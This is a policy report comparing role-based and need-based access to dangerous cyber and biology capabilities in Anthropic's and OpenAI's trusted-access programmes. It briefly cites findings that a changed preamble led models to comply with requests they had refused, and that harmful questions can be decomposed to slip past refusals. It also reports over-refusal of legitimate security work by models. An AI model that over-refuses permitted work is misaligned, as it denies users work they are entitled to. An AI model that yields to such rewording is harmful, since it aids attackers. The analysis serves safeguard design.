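# Role or Need as the Basis for Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

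## What trusted access is, and what counts as a role or a need

Under a trusted-access programme, an AI developer gives vetted users capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. Most such programmes concern cyber or biological capabilities, which are dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve protective or scientific work and attack. For example, the owner of a system can use a model that writes working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) to find out whether a flaw matters, and a thief can use the same model to break in. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse restricted requests from ordinary users, or adds a safeguard classifier, a smaller automated system that detects restricted requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes them. It relaxes these controls for users who have passed its checks.

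Shevlane (2022) named the general idea behind trusted access in *Structured Access*. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers controlled interaction with it, under rules about who may use it and for what purpose. One of his early examples was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only to approved users. Schemes built around dangerous capabilities came later. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 14, 2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on October 6, 2026, has three tiers, each with its own permitted activities, entry criteria and security duties.

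Shevlane's rules about who gets access and for what purpose combine two questions. This usually does no harm, because the people with the right job also have the right task. The dispute is about cases where someone has only one of the two. Should applicants get access because of the kind of person or organisation they are, or because they have shown that a particular piece of work requires it?

### Why the wording of a request does not settle the matter

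Two hypothetical applicants send the same request to the same model. One is a penetration tester, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the results. He holds a recognised accreditation but currently has no client. The other is an administrator at a small hospital, with no security title. She has just learned that a server relaying readings from bedside monitors is reachable from the open internet, and that its manufacturer has announced a flaw in it. She must find out this week whether an outsider could use that flaw. Both applicants ask the model to write an exploit for the flaw and show them how to run it against the device, and a criminal who had found the hospital's server could ask for the same thing.

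Some requests can be recognized as dangerous from their content alone. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives a series of requests that starts with a scan of a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. A defender or an intruder might ask for this, but the scan alone does little of an attacker's work. If the user also asks for exploits for whatever the scan finds, the model is doing the main technical part of an attack. If the user then asks it to find vulnerable targets online and run the exploits against them, the attacker has almost nothing left to do. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security firm Irregular, propose that developers judge requests by how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it supplies, how much it would help a defender,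 and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. They deliberately exclude stated intent, since a malicious user will simply lie about it. In one of their tests, three frontier models refused a request and then carried out an identical set of actions when it came with a different preamble.

This is a sensible way to sort requests, and it settles the easy cases at either end. But the tester, the administrator and the criminal make requests with the same substance, so a developer who judges by content alone has to give all three the same answer. Linder and colleagues recognize this limitation and suggest, as an extension, that more thoroughly verified users could get more permissive treatment.

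Telling a model about one's role may not help a user get access. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 prompts from a collegiate competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, and 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload". They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students stated their authorisation ("I'm on the blue team"), against 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Students may have mentioned their authorisation mostly when asking for sensitive help, which would account for some of the difference. But when the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the statement, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, since a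 model does not always answer the same prompt in the same way.

These rates come from old models and may not hold for current ones, but the underlying problem remains. Anyone can type that they have permission, so there is good reason for a model not to become less strict when a user does. Becoming stricter is harder to defend, and Campbell and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, treat it as a failure. A claim of authorisation can only count if it reaches the developer by some route other than the chat.

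In biology, the content itself is harder to judge. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that software that compares a designed sequence with known pathogens will miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them, and that nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will cause disease. They conclude that a developer that cannot tell whether an output is dangerous should also ask whether it trusts the person requesting it.

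### Wybitul's proposal

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the problem. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. Wybitul puts such questions in a grey zone, where harm depends on who is asking and why, and argues that a safety system without that information refuses legitimate users (over-refusal) and answers malicious ones (under-refusal). Under-refusal matters more than it may seem to, because an attacker can break a plainly harmful question into harmless-looking ones and collect the answers one at a time. Better defences against jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, do not prevent this, because the attacker is not tricking the model.

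He proposes that developers work with experts in a field to sort sensitive knowledge into content categories by risk, and attach to each category a check that users must pass. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and material on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification. A classifier monitors the model's output. If the output falls into a restricted category and the user has not passed the matching check, the system refuses and tells the user which check is missing. When the classification is uncertain, the system may instead answer under closer logging and review.

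Wybitul makes his strongest claim for this scheme in the case of over-refusal. If the developer requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user is worse off, because they can get verified or accept the refusal they would have had anyway. He is right about usefulness, but his claim about safety holds only if, as he acknowledges, the checks are strict enough to keep out nearly all adversaries. Any who get through gain something that a blanket refusal would have denied them. Using the scheme against under-refusal has a more obvious drawback, because the developer must require verification for questions it now answers without it.

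Wybitul proposed this scheme at a 2025 workshop on technical AI governance and ran no experiments. He says nobody has validated any of his three ways of classifying output for this use, and he calls the most ambitious, which would confine each sensitive subject to a separable module inside the model, entirely theoretical. He also warns that some harmful knowledge may not break down into parts that legitimate users can do without, that a certificate available in one country may not exist in another, and that tying names to questions creates a risk of surveillance.

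Wybitul defines the grey zone by who is asking and why, but the checks he proposes (identity documents, institutional log-ins, government certificates) bear almost entirely on who is asking. He does not discuss this further gap. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder has met a standard for handling dangerous organisms, but not that she has a reason to ask a particular question about surface proteins. So the framework, as he illustrates it, bases access on role rather than need, and he gives no argument for that choice.

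### Identity, role, need and security

Programmes ask about four things, often on one form: identity, role, need and security. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic asked all applicants for identity documents and security controls. It also asked testing firms seeking its middle tier for professional accreditation or similar evidence, and applicants to the highest tier for an account of what the lower tier could not do.

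*Identity* is the simplest. Identity verification establishes that a person or organisation is who it claims to be, but it doesn't show a role or a need. The tester and the administrator both pass. Verification lets the developer trace misuse to someone and keep out people on sanctions lists.

*Security* concerns the applicant's own systems: how staff log in, how long access keys stay valid, and which machines they use. A thief who steals an honest applicant's key gains that applicant's access. Developers often accept an attestation on these matters, which is a signed statement that they may not check. The two sides of the dispute don't divide over security, because supporters of either can insist on it.

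*Role* is who the user is, which includes more than their job title. It covers affiliation (an employer or membership of a professional body), credentials (a passed exam, a licence or an accreditation) and track record (published research, or flaws the applicant has found and reported). Having one of these doesn't imply having the others. A hospital's cleaners and network engineers share an affiliation but usually have different credentials. A credential is evidence that someone was competent when they were examined, while a track record shows what they have done since, if they did it in public.

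*Need* is harder to define, and people often use the word when they mean only part of it. A full need has three parts: a legitimate purpose, necessity and a boundary. The purpose is what the applicant says they will use the capability for, and it is legitimate if the work is lawful and the owners of any systems it touches have agreed to it. Purpose is the weakest part, because the applicant may be able to do legitimate work without the restricted capability. Necessity is the claim that the work cannot reasonably be done with less access. The boundary limits access to a documented piece of work that requires the capability, and it can be a project, a set of systems or a date.

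Writers draw these lines in different places. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguish legitimate users from legitimate use, which is close to the distinction between role and purpose. Feldman and colleagues would have a research institution confirm an applicant's identity and role and separately vouch for the proposed use. They would also check later conduct against the declared purpose. If a user generates sequences resembling viral proteins, a reviewer can let it pass if the declared purpose was developing influenza vaccines, but should seek an explanation if it was analysing mitochondrial genomes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts "legitimate need" first among the grounds for access to the most capable systems, alongside organisational responsibility, technical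 safeguards and the consequences of misuse.

Ordinary phrases can make it hard to tell whether a criterion is about role or need. In another October 2026 version of its programme page, Anthropic said that access depends partly on "the work an organization does". The explanation further down the page is about an organisation's main business, which is a matter of role, although the phrase itself sounds like need.

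The phrase "role-based access control" can also cause confusion, because it has a settled meaning in computing that has little to do with this dispute. NIST's *role-based access control (RBAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as access control based on user roles, whose permissions typically reflect what people need "to perform defined functions within an organization". A hospital uses it when it lets every ward nurse open patient charts without listing the nurses one by one. The role already accounts for need, since the employer drew up the job and knows what it requires. An AI developer looking at a stranger's accreditation doesn't know what that person's work requires. In what follows, role-based access means only that the developer grants access because of who the user is.

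### Whom each rule admits

Put the two applicants through these questions and they come out almost as opposites.

| Question | Penetration tester | Hospital administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Security of systems | Good | Doubtful |
| Affiliation | Security profession | Hospital, outside any security team |
| Credential | Accreditation | None |
| Track record | Past tests | None |
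| Legitimate purpose | Testing in general, no named system | Test of the hospital's own device, with its consent |
| Necessity | Nothing to measure it against | Arguable |
| Limits of project and time | None to set | One device, one week |

Under a pure role rule, the developer gives the tester access and refuses the administrator. The tester keeps his access while he is idle, and the rule doesn't limit it to particular systems. Under a pure need rule, the administrator gets access for one device and one week, and the tester gets none until he signs a contract.

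Both results depend on how the developer reads the rule. If working for a hospital counts as a role, the administrator passes the role rule, and so does every other hospital employee. If the developer interprets necessity strictly, she may fail the need rule as well, because she could unplug the server, wait for the manufacturer's patch or hire a professional to test it, such as the idle tester, who would then have a need of his own. Whether she can "reasonably" do any of these depends on how the ward would manage without its monitors and how soon a tester could come, and the developer wouldn't know either from an application form.

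People favour one of three rules for granting access. Under access by role, the developer establishes who the applicant is and, after admitting them, lets them choose what lawful work to do. Under access by need, the developer opens a restricted capability only for a documented piece of work that requires it, and closes it again when the work is done. Under a graded mix, identity or role is enough for the less dangerous capabilities, and the developer asks for more proof of need as the possible harm grows.

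## How cyber programmes decide who gets access

Anthropic and OpenAI both divide cyber access into tiers, but their higher tiers mostly require stronger proof of role and tighter security, so they only partly follow the graded mix. Of the two, only Anthropic publishes a test of necessity, and it applies that test only to applicants for its highest tier.

### The two routes that Anthropic merged

Until October 2026, Anthropic granted cyber access through Project Glasswing and an earlier form of the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). It described both routes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), when it replaced them. They roughly matched the two sides of the dispute.

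Project Glasswing gave Anthropic's Mythos models to organisations that secure the most critical software. It started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic admitted 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said it would next give priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. These are all kinds of organisation, and none is described in terms of a particular piece of work.

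*Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Glasswing participants found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. This is decent evidence that organisations chosen by role will use a capability without naming a project first. It doesn't show that selecting by need would have done worse, because members of the other programme had different models.

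The earlier CVP had a single level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models. Its application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* (undated), was for people whose work the safeguards were blocking and who believed that work was legitimate. An undated Anthropic help page from the same stage invited applications from anyone whose use had "a legitimate defensive purpose" and was running into the safeguards. The criteria therefore covered purpose and, because the model had already refused the work, necessity. This was only a rough test of necessity, since a refusal from one model doesn't show that the applicant had no other way to do the job.

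An apparent approval email from Anthropic (2026), dated September 2 and posted online by its recipient, limited the approval to one organisation's account and a "dual-use scope". Ransomware development stayed blocked regardless of the applicant's status.

Anthropic had planned for a larger CVP to give many more organisations access to Mythos-class capabilities "for specific cyberdefense tasks", which suggests access by need. The programme it launched on October 6 is broader, because each tier lets suitable kinds of organisation do a whole category of work.

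### Defense Access

The following description of the three tiers is based on Anthropic's help page as of December 2, 2026. Anyone can use the company's generally available models to review code, patch known issues and triage security alerts. Defense Access, the lowest tier, also lets users respond to incidents, analyze malware, build detection tools and confirm that reported vulnerabilities are real.

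Individual applicants verify their identity with a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations identify themselves by legal name, address and registration number. All applicants also state their purpose by describing their security work and how they will use Claude, and attest to basic security controls for logins and keys. They then accept the programme's terms.

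Anthropic says this tier is for security teams, other employees who regularly do security work, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, individual researchers and bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for finding flaws in their products. It lists no specific proof of role for the tier. In October, Help Net Security described the eligible researchers as those with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic hasn't said how long that record must be. It advises applicants in general to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

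The tier has no necessity test and no default limit on the number of users. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user in the organisation, so an accountant gets the same access as a security engineer. On the larger Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns access to chosen groups, and Anthropic advises against giving it to people who do no security work. The employer then decides who has a suitable role, as in ordinary role-based access control.

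The hospital administrator from the earlier example could probably get her hospital into this tier, Defense Access, but it might not cover all of her request. It covers confirming that the flaw is real. Her request also involved exploit development and penetration testing, which Anthropic puts in the tier above.

### Red Team Access

Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, the imitation of known attackers, and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 users. Anthropic intends the tier for penetration-testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is offensive security.

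This tier is much less restricted than the one below. Help Net Security reported a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges to see whether it could plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These figures show how much attack capability an organisation gains by passing the Red Team checks, but they are weak evidence of how often Defense Access interrupts a defender's ordinary work, because the challenges are attack operations.

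Those checks depend on the kind of organisation, and the evidence that Anthropic asks for is mostly about role.

| Applicant | Evidence of identity and role | Evidence about the work |
|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, lead and approximate size; and one of the following: staff with offensive security certificates, public work such as research or talks, or a redacted internal test report | Confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance |
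| Testing firm | One of the following in the firm's own name: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation | None listed |
| Smaller testing firm without any of those | All of the following: a business registration at least one year old, public information about its testing services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the last 12 months | Only what the last of these documents happens to contain |
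| Government red team | The team's name, lead and approximate size, and one of the same three items as an in-house team | The same confirmation as an in-house team |

CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws, and FIRST is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. To prove that its organisation has a security programme, an in-house team can submit the cybersecurity section of the organisation's latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report (both from outside audits), or evidence of a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. An operator of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in its sector, and must also supply its listing in the sector's registry.

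A testing firm that another body has already vouched for needs only one piece of evidence, while a smaller firm without that endorsement needs four weaker ones. This is a reasonable way to judge competence and good standing, but it means a firm with a recent CVE credit can pass without telling Anthropic about any current job, while a smaller firm must provide paperwork from its clients or its tests.

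The smaller firm's statement of work comes closest to a documented need, since it normally describes one job for one client. But Anthropic accepts a test report or a client reference instead, and either can concern finished work, so the requirement looks more like a check on track record. Applicants don't have to show that the job requires Claude, and they don't lose access after the job is finished.

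The confirmation that in-house and government teams give is relevant to need, because the system owner's consent is part of a legitimate purpose. But it covers all of the team's future tests without identifying any specific system. For security, every organisation seeking this tier attests to stricter login rules, control over its devices and outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff.

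Anthropic also limits who can use the access. After approval, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. This stops the organisation from sharing the capability with other teams, but the named team can move from one system to another without applying again.

The idle penetration tester cannot enter this tier as an individual. If he has a firm with a recognised accreditation, the firm may qualify even with no client. If only he is accredited, the firm has to use the route for smaller firms, which requires it to employ a second certified tester.

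### Specialized Access

The highest tier covers authorised testing of systems such as flight operations, power grids and the networks that carry payments between banks, as well as research into the most severe attack techniques. An organisation may have at most 25 users. Some acts are still forbidden at this tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

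Anthropic says that an organisation's role as an operator of critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify it for this tier, and that most operators working on defence don't need the tier. An applicant must show that it has authority to test systems of this type, which concerns purpose, and must "detail the activities you can't accomplish in the Red Team Access tier", which tests necessity. It must also attest to further security controls, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

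The necessity test has a practical advantage over simply asking applicants whether they need access. An applicant that qualifies for a lower tier receives it while its review continues, so it can try the work there and give Anthropic a list of what the safeguards blocked. Anthropic can check that list against its own system more easily than it can check a claim about the applicant's business.

But the test compares Specialized Access only with the tier below, Red Team Access. Applicants don't have to show that they couldn't do the work with other tools or by hiring someone. The test also applies to types of activity, so a team that has shown why Red Team Access is inadequate for testing power grids doesn't have to name a particular grid or a finishing date. In this report's terms, Anthropic asks about purpose and part of necessity, and limits access to a small team rather than to a piece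 of work.

Anthropic suggests that an approved organisation apply a similar test to its own staff. Administrators would reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and give everyone else a lower level of access.

Members of Project Glasswing, who numbered about 200 by June, are exempt from the necessity test for the models they already use. They move into this tier without a new approval, according to the October 24, 2026 version of Anthropic's page. Anthropic chose them for the software or infrastructure they protect, while newcomers must explain what they cannot do with less access.

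### A separate approval for customers' work

Approval for a tier covers internal use, meaning security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic also counts independent bug bounty research as internal use. Work for customers needs a second approval, which affects penetration-testing firms most because they are paid to test customers' systems.

A firm can apply for this second approval once it has been admitted to a tier. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude on the customer's behalf, review the results and hand over only finished deliverables, so the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The firm must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a named company officer must sign off. By December Anthropic was also accepting applications for what it calls constrained products, defensive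 tools whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It wasn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

Each service or product needs its own approval, so here Anthropic considers the specific use as well as the organisation. But the approval covers the whole service, so a firm that has approval for a managed testing service doesn't have to submit each new client's contract. Anthropic uses this approval mainly to control diversion, which means passing approved access or its outputs to unapproved people or uses.

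Building the capability into a product can also reduce how much the developer has to know about the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (undated) announced that Enterprise customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. The tool limits the model to one kind of task, so customers don't have to justify access to a less restricted model.

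### How OpenAI's tiers developed

OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, in May 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). Daybreak relies on Trusted Access for Cyber, a system of approvals that OpenAI had started three months earlier.

As of June 3, 2026, a copy of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed three levels of access. Everyone had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals for tasks such as malware analysis and patch validation. A smaller group, subject to stronger verification, had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for red teaming and penetration testing. OpenAI said that this level became relevant "only when authorized workflows require offensive cyber capabilities". It offered this as guidance on which level to request, and did not say that applicants had to prove such a need.

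OpenAI then renamed the approved levels in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 10, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for teams whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red teaming. OpenAI listed the controls on access as identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved use, and legal attestations.

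The same announcement reports how often OpenAI's models complied with requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of the requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI designed this internal test around the hardest requests, so it understates how much Blue helps a defender who analyses malware. For offensive testing, however, Blue made almost no difference, so applicants needed Red.

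### How OpenAI checks individuals and organisations

In August OpenAI described both the Blue and Red tiers as open to approved individuals. By November 30, 2026, individuals could apply only for Blue, though OpenAI said that some might have access to Red as an exception.

To get Blue, an individual must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, a physical security key and a completed identity check, according to a November 28 copy of an OpenAI troubleshooting page. The programme isn't available in every region. An applicant can meet all of these conditions without working in security. According to the same page, OpenAI found a fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected individuals and told them to apply again.

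OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* (copy dated November 30, 2026) describes a longer route for organisations. The organisation fills in an intake form, and Persona, an outside verification company, contacts it to confirm the business's identity. OpenAI then runs what it calls internal eligibility and suitability checks and tells the organisation whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. It assesses eligibility for Red separately.

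OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form (copy of November 28) asks for "additional identification and professional use-case information". One early question is whether the applicant is a government entity or works in direct support of one. OpenAI says reviewers may also ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it wants to support, and the account or workspace it expects to use. The organisation's capabilities are evidence of its role, and its description of the defensive work states its purpose in seeking access.

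OpenAI says it weighs four factors when deciding what access to approve: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor is not clearly a matter of either role or need. A maintainer of widely used open-source software would presumably score well on it, since every patch helps many people. The hospital administrator might score badly because she wants to protect one device, even though her need is more definite than the maintainer's. OpenAI gives no weights for the four factors, so an applicant cannot tell whether a strong need makes up for a small contribution to everyone else's security.

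A commercial contract doesn't guarantee access to OpenAI's Daybreak. Approved users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Their use must also be internal, as under Anthropic's tiers. Ordinary Daybreak access excludes "externally offered security services", so a penetration-testing firm can't use it for client work, even with the client's explicit permission. OpenAI directs externally facing work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

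An approval specifies the models, the users and the workspace or API project it covers. An API project is a part of the customer's OpenAI account that has its own keys and can hold any number of jobs. OpenAI advises customers to start with a narrow task and name someone to review it, but its rules don't end access when that task is finished.

The reduced safeguards also stay off by default after approval. An administrator must enable them for particular users or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user who signs in through ChatGPT must switch them on before making a request. This keeps them out of work unrelated to security, but it doesn't test need, since the published steps don't require the user to give a reason. To check that the access works, OpenAI suggests asking the model for a working exploit of a known flaw in the web framework React, to run only on the user's own machine.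 The suggested prompt includes no reason for wanting the exploit, and the model's answer depends on the account and its settings.

### Access to Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI set tighter terms for its later models. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability, one step above High, and OpenAI restricted access to some of the model's cyber capabilities, as Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

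By November 30, users approved for Blue got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but most of them still had the standard safeguards on Astra. An organisation needed Red to relax those. OpenAI said it was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, and that Blue users could meanwhile use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI's published terms do not require applicants for Astra to show what they tried with Sol and why it failed. OpenAI could add this as a test of necessity, much as Anthropic does for its Red Team tier.

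They do contain an exception that depends on affiliation. According to a note to OpenAI's table of models, a person with Blue access gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra if their workspace belongs to an organisation approved for Red. Two analysts who have passed the checks for Blue and are examining the same malware can therefore get different answers from the same model because of who employs them. The exception doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, for which a person must obtain Red and enable it for the request.

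OpenAI added another approval step when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. Every organisation in Red can use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, but needs separate approval for the new model. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a limited number of Red customers, with added identity and account-security requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relayed a report by the security news site CyberScoop. OpenAI publishes the technical set-up these customers must have, which includes a list of the network addresses they will connect from, but its help pages don't explain how it chooses among the Red organisations that ask for access.

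OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". A model that reliably did so would enforce one part of a need rule, the boundary, during the work. But because the researcher sets the scope, he could include a system that he has no permission to test, and the training wouldn't by itself reveal that he was lying.

### The criteria side by side

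The table combines Anthropic's terms of December 2, 2026 with OpenAI's terms of November 28 and 30. Both companies also require security controls at every level, and these are generally stricter at higher levels.

| Programme and tier | Identity | Role | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVP: Defense Access | Photo ID or business details | Security work; no fixed proof | Description of the work and intended use |
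| CVP: Red Team Access | Business details | Offensive team or testing firm, with proof | Description of the work; in-house and government teams also confirm authorisation |
| CVP: Specialized Access | Business details and in-depth review | Team that tests critical systems | Authority to test such systems; account of what Red Team Access cannot do |
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Identity check; minimum age 18 | No published proof | Intended use, among other factors |
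| Daybreak Blue, organisations | Business check | Cybersecurity capabilities; no published threshold | Intended use and defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Business check | Approved organisations only; grounds unpublished | Advanced authorised work; no published necessity test |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Checks beyond those for Red | Red organisations only; grounds for selection unpublished | No published necessity test |

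Anthropic publishes what a Red Team applicant must submit, but warns that meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. It doesn't publish how detailed a Specialized applicant's account of blocked work must be, or what would make Anthropic reject it. OpenAI discloses less. It names the factors it weighs but doesn't say what would satisfy any of them, or publish the suitability checks that decide who enters Red. When an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

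## How biology programmes decide who gets access

OpenAI and Anthropic give access to biological capabilities mainly to institutions. An individual can get the lowest level of cyber access from either company, but OpenAI requires biology applicants to belong to an organisation, and Anthropic reserves its strongest biology model for vetted organisations. OpenAI therefore mainly checks the institution and its purpose. Only one of its routes, a sponsorship scheme, requires a detailed proposal about a particular project.

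### OpenAI's four routes

The routes differ mainly in which model they give access to. Trusted Access for Biology Research covers OpenAI's mainline models. Its application form and terms, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* (copy of September 1, 2026), direct organisations that need OpenAI's "most bio-capable models" to GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for life-sciences research. Rosalind Biodefense pays for the use of GPT-Rosalind in defensive projects. The Life Science Research Special Access Program gives selected institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services.

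Scientists can use OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind to analyse sequencing data, compare candidate drugs, work out how a variant might change a protein, and troubleshoot experiments. The product page *Rosalind* (copy of October 24, 2026) offers the model to "eligible organizations" without defining eligibility. Organisations that want to build it into their own software through the API must pass an eligibility review. OpenAI also offers a downloadable application, Rosalind Workbench, that connects the model to scientific tools, but OpenAI doesn't say on the page whether people who download it go through the same review.

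OpenAI's Special Access Program seems to be the oldest route. Its help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program* (copy of July 7, 2026), refers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025 and the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology. Only institutions with an existing service agreement are eligible, and they request an application from their account representative. OpenAI then considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. The service agreement shows that an institution is a customer, but it isn't evidence of a role in biology or a need for access. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks outputs associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.

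### What the biology form requires

Trusted Access for Biology Research has the most detailed terms of the four. An applicant must complete the form accurately, prove its identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and agree to supply more documents whenever OpenAI asks. It must also have a biology research purpose consistent with its institutional mission.

A cancer institute that wants to study tumour genetics clearly meets this last condition, while a software company that suddenly wants to study how viruses spread would need to explain why. The condition is useful because OpenAI can compare the stated purpose with the institution's public work. But this turns a question about purpose into one about role, because the purpose is credible when it is something that kind of institution would do.

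After approval, the customer may use the programme only for legitimate, beneficial and institutionally authorised research that its approved application describes. OpenAI says this may include:

- biomedical research
- clinical and public-health work
- development of therapies, vaccines, diagnostics and medical countermeasures (products that protect people against biological threats)
- genomics, bioinformatics, computational biology and the analysis of biological data
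- laboratory research support
- biosafety, biosecurity and responsible-research activities
- regulatory, quality-assurance and compliance work
- scientific education under an institution's supervision
- life-sciences diligence, which presumably means the checks that investors make before they put money into a biotechnology company

The terms also deal with insiders who misuse legitimate access. Institutions attest on the form to misconduct policies and reporting channels, such as a whistleblower scheme. The form also covers basic controls, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The institution must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or compromise, and of any breach of the terms.

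Involving the institution is useful because colleagues may notice things that a developer reading prompts cannot, such as a researcher who has begun working alone at night with an organism outside his project. But OpenAI relies on the institution to report misuse, which is against the institution's own interest. OpenAI can respond by ending access without a refund, and the institution must cover third parties' claims arising from use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. Hiding misuse also breaches the terms, but OpenAI can act on that breach only if it finds out.

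### Whether the form tests for need

OpenAI says these measures help it distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users from actors without a legitimate scientific need". This contrasts two groups that can overlap. A respected, well-run institute may want fewer refusals just for convenience. A fish farm losing its stock to an unidentified virus has an urgent reason to ask about virology, but research isn't its mission, and it probably has nobody to put in charge of insider threats.

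Of the three parts of a full need, the form covers purpose reasonably well, but none of its listed requirements concerns necessity. Applicants don't have to say what they tried under the ordinary safeguards, what OpenAI's system blocked, or why they can't do the work without more access. The approved uses also suggest that necessity carries little weight, since they can include compliance work and investors' due diligence as well as vaccine development. The first two may involve a lot of reading about biology but seldom require the details that a safeguard classifier would withhold, while a vaccine developer may need such details every week.

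Customers may do only what their application describes, so the scope of their access depends on how they word it. A laboratory that writes "a vaccine against Lassa fever" is limited to that project, and it would have to report a switch to another virus because customers must tell OpenAI about material changes to the information they gave. If it wrote "vaccine development" instead, it could move from one pathogen to the next, probably without reporting the change. Applicants therefore have a reason to prefer broad wording. The terms set no minimum level of detail and no date on which access ends.

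A modest version of OpenAI's claim is true. The requirements should stop people who have no biological work to do, or no institution willing to vouch for them. They are much weaker against a real institution with a bad purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Such a programme could apply through a genuine institute whose published mission matches its cover story.

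### Proposals for biodefence projects

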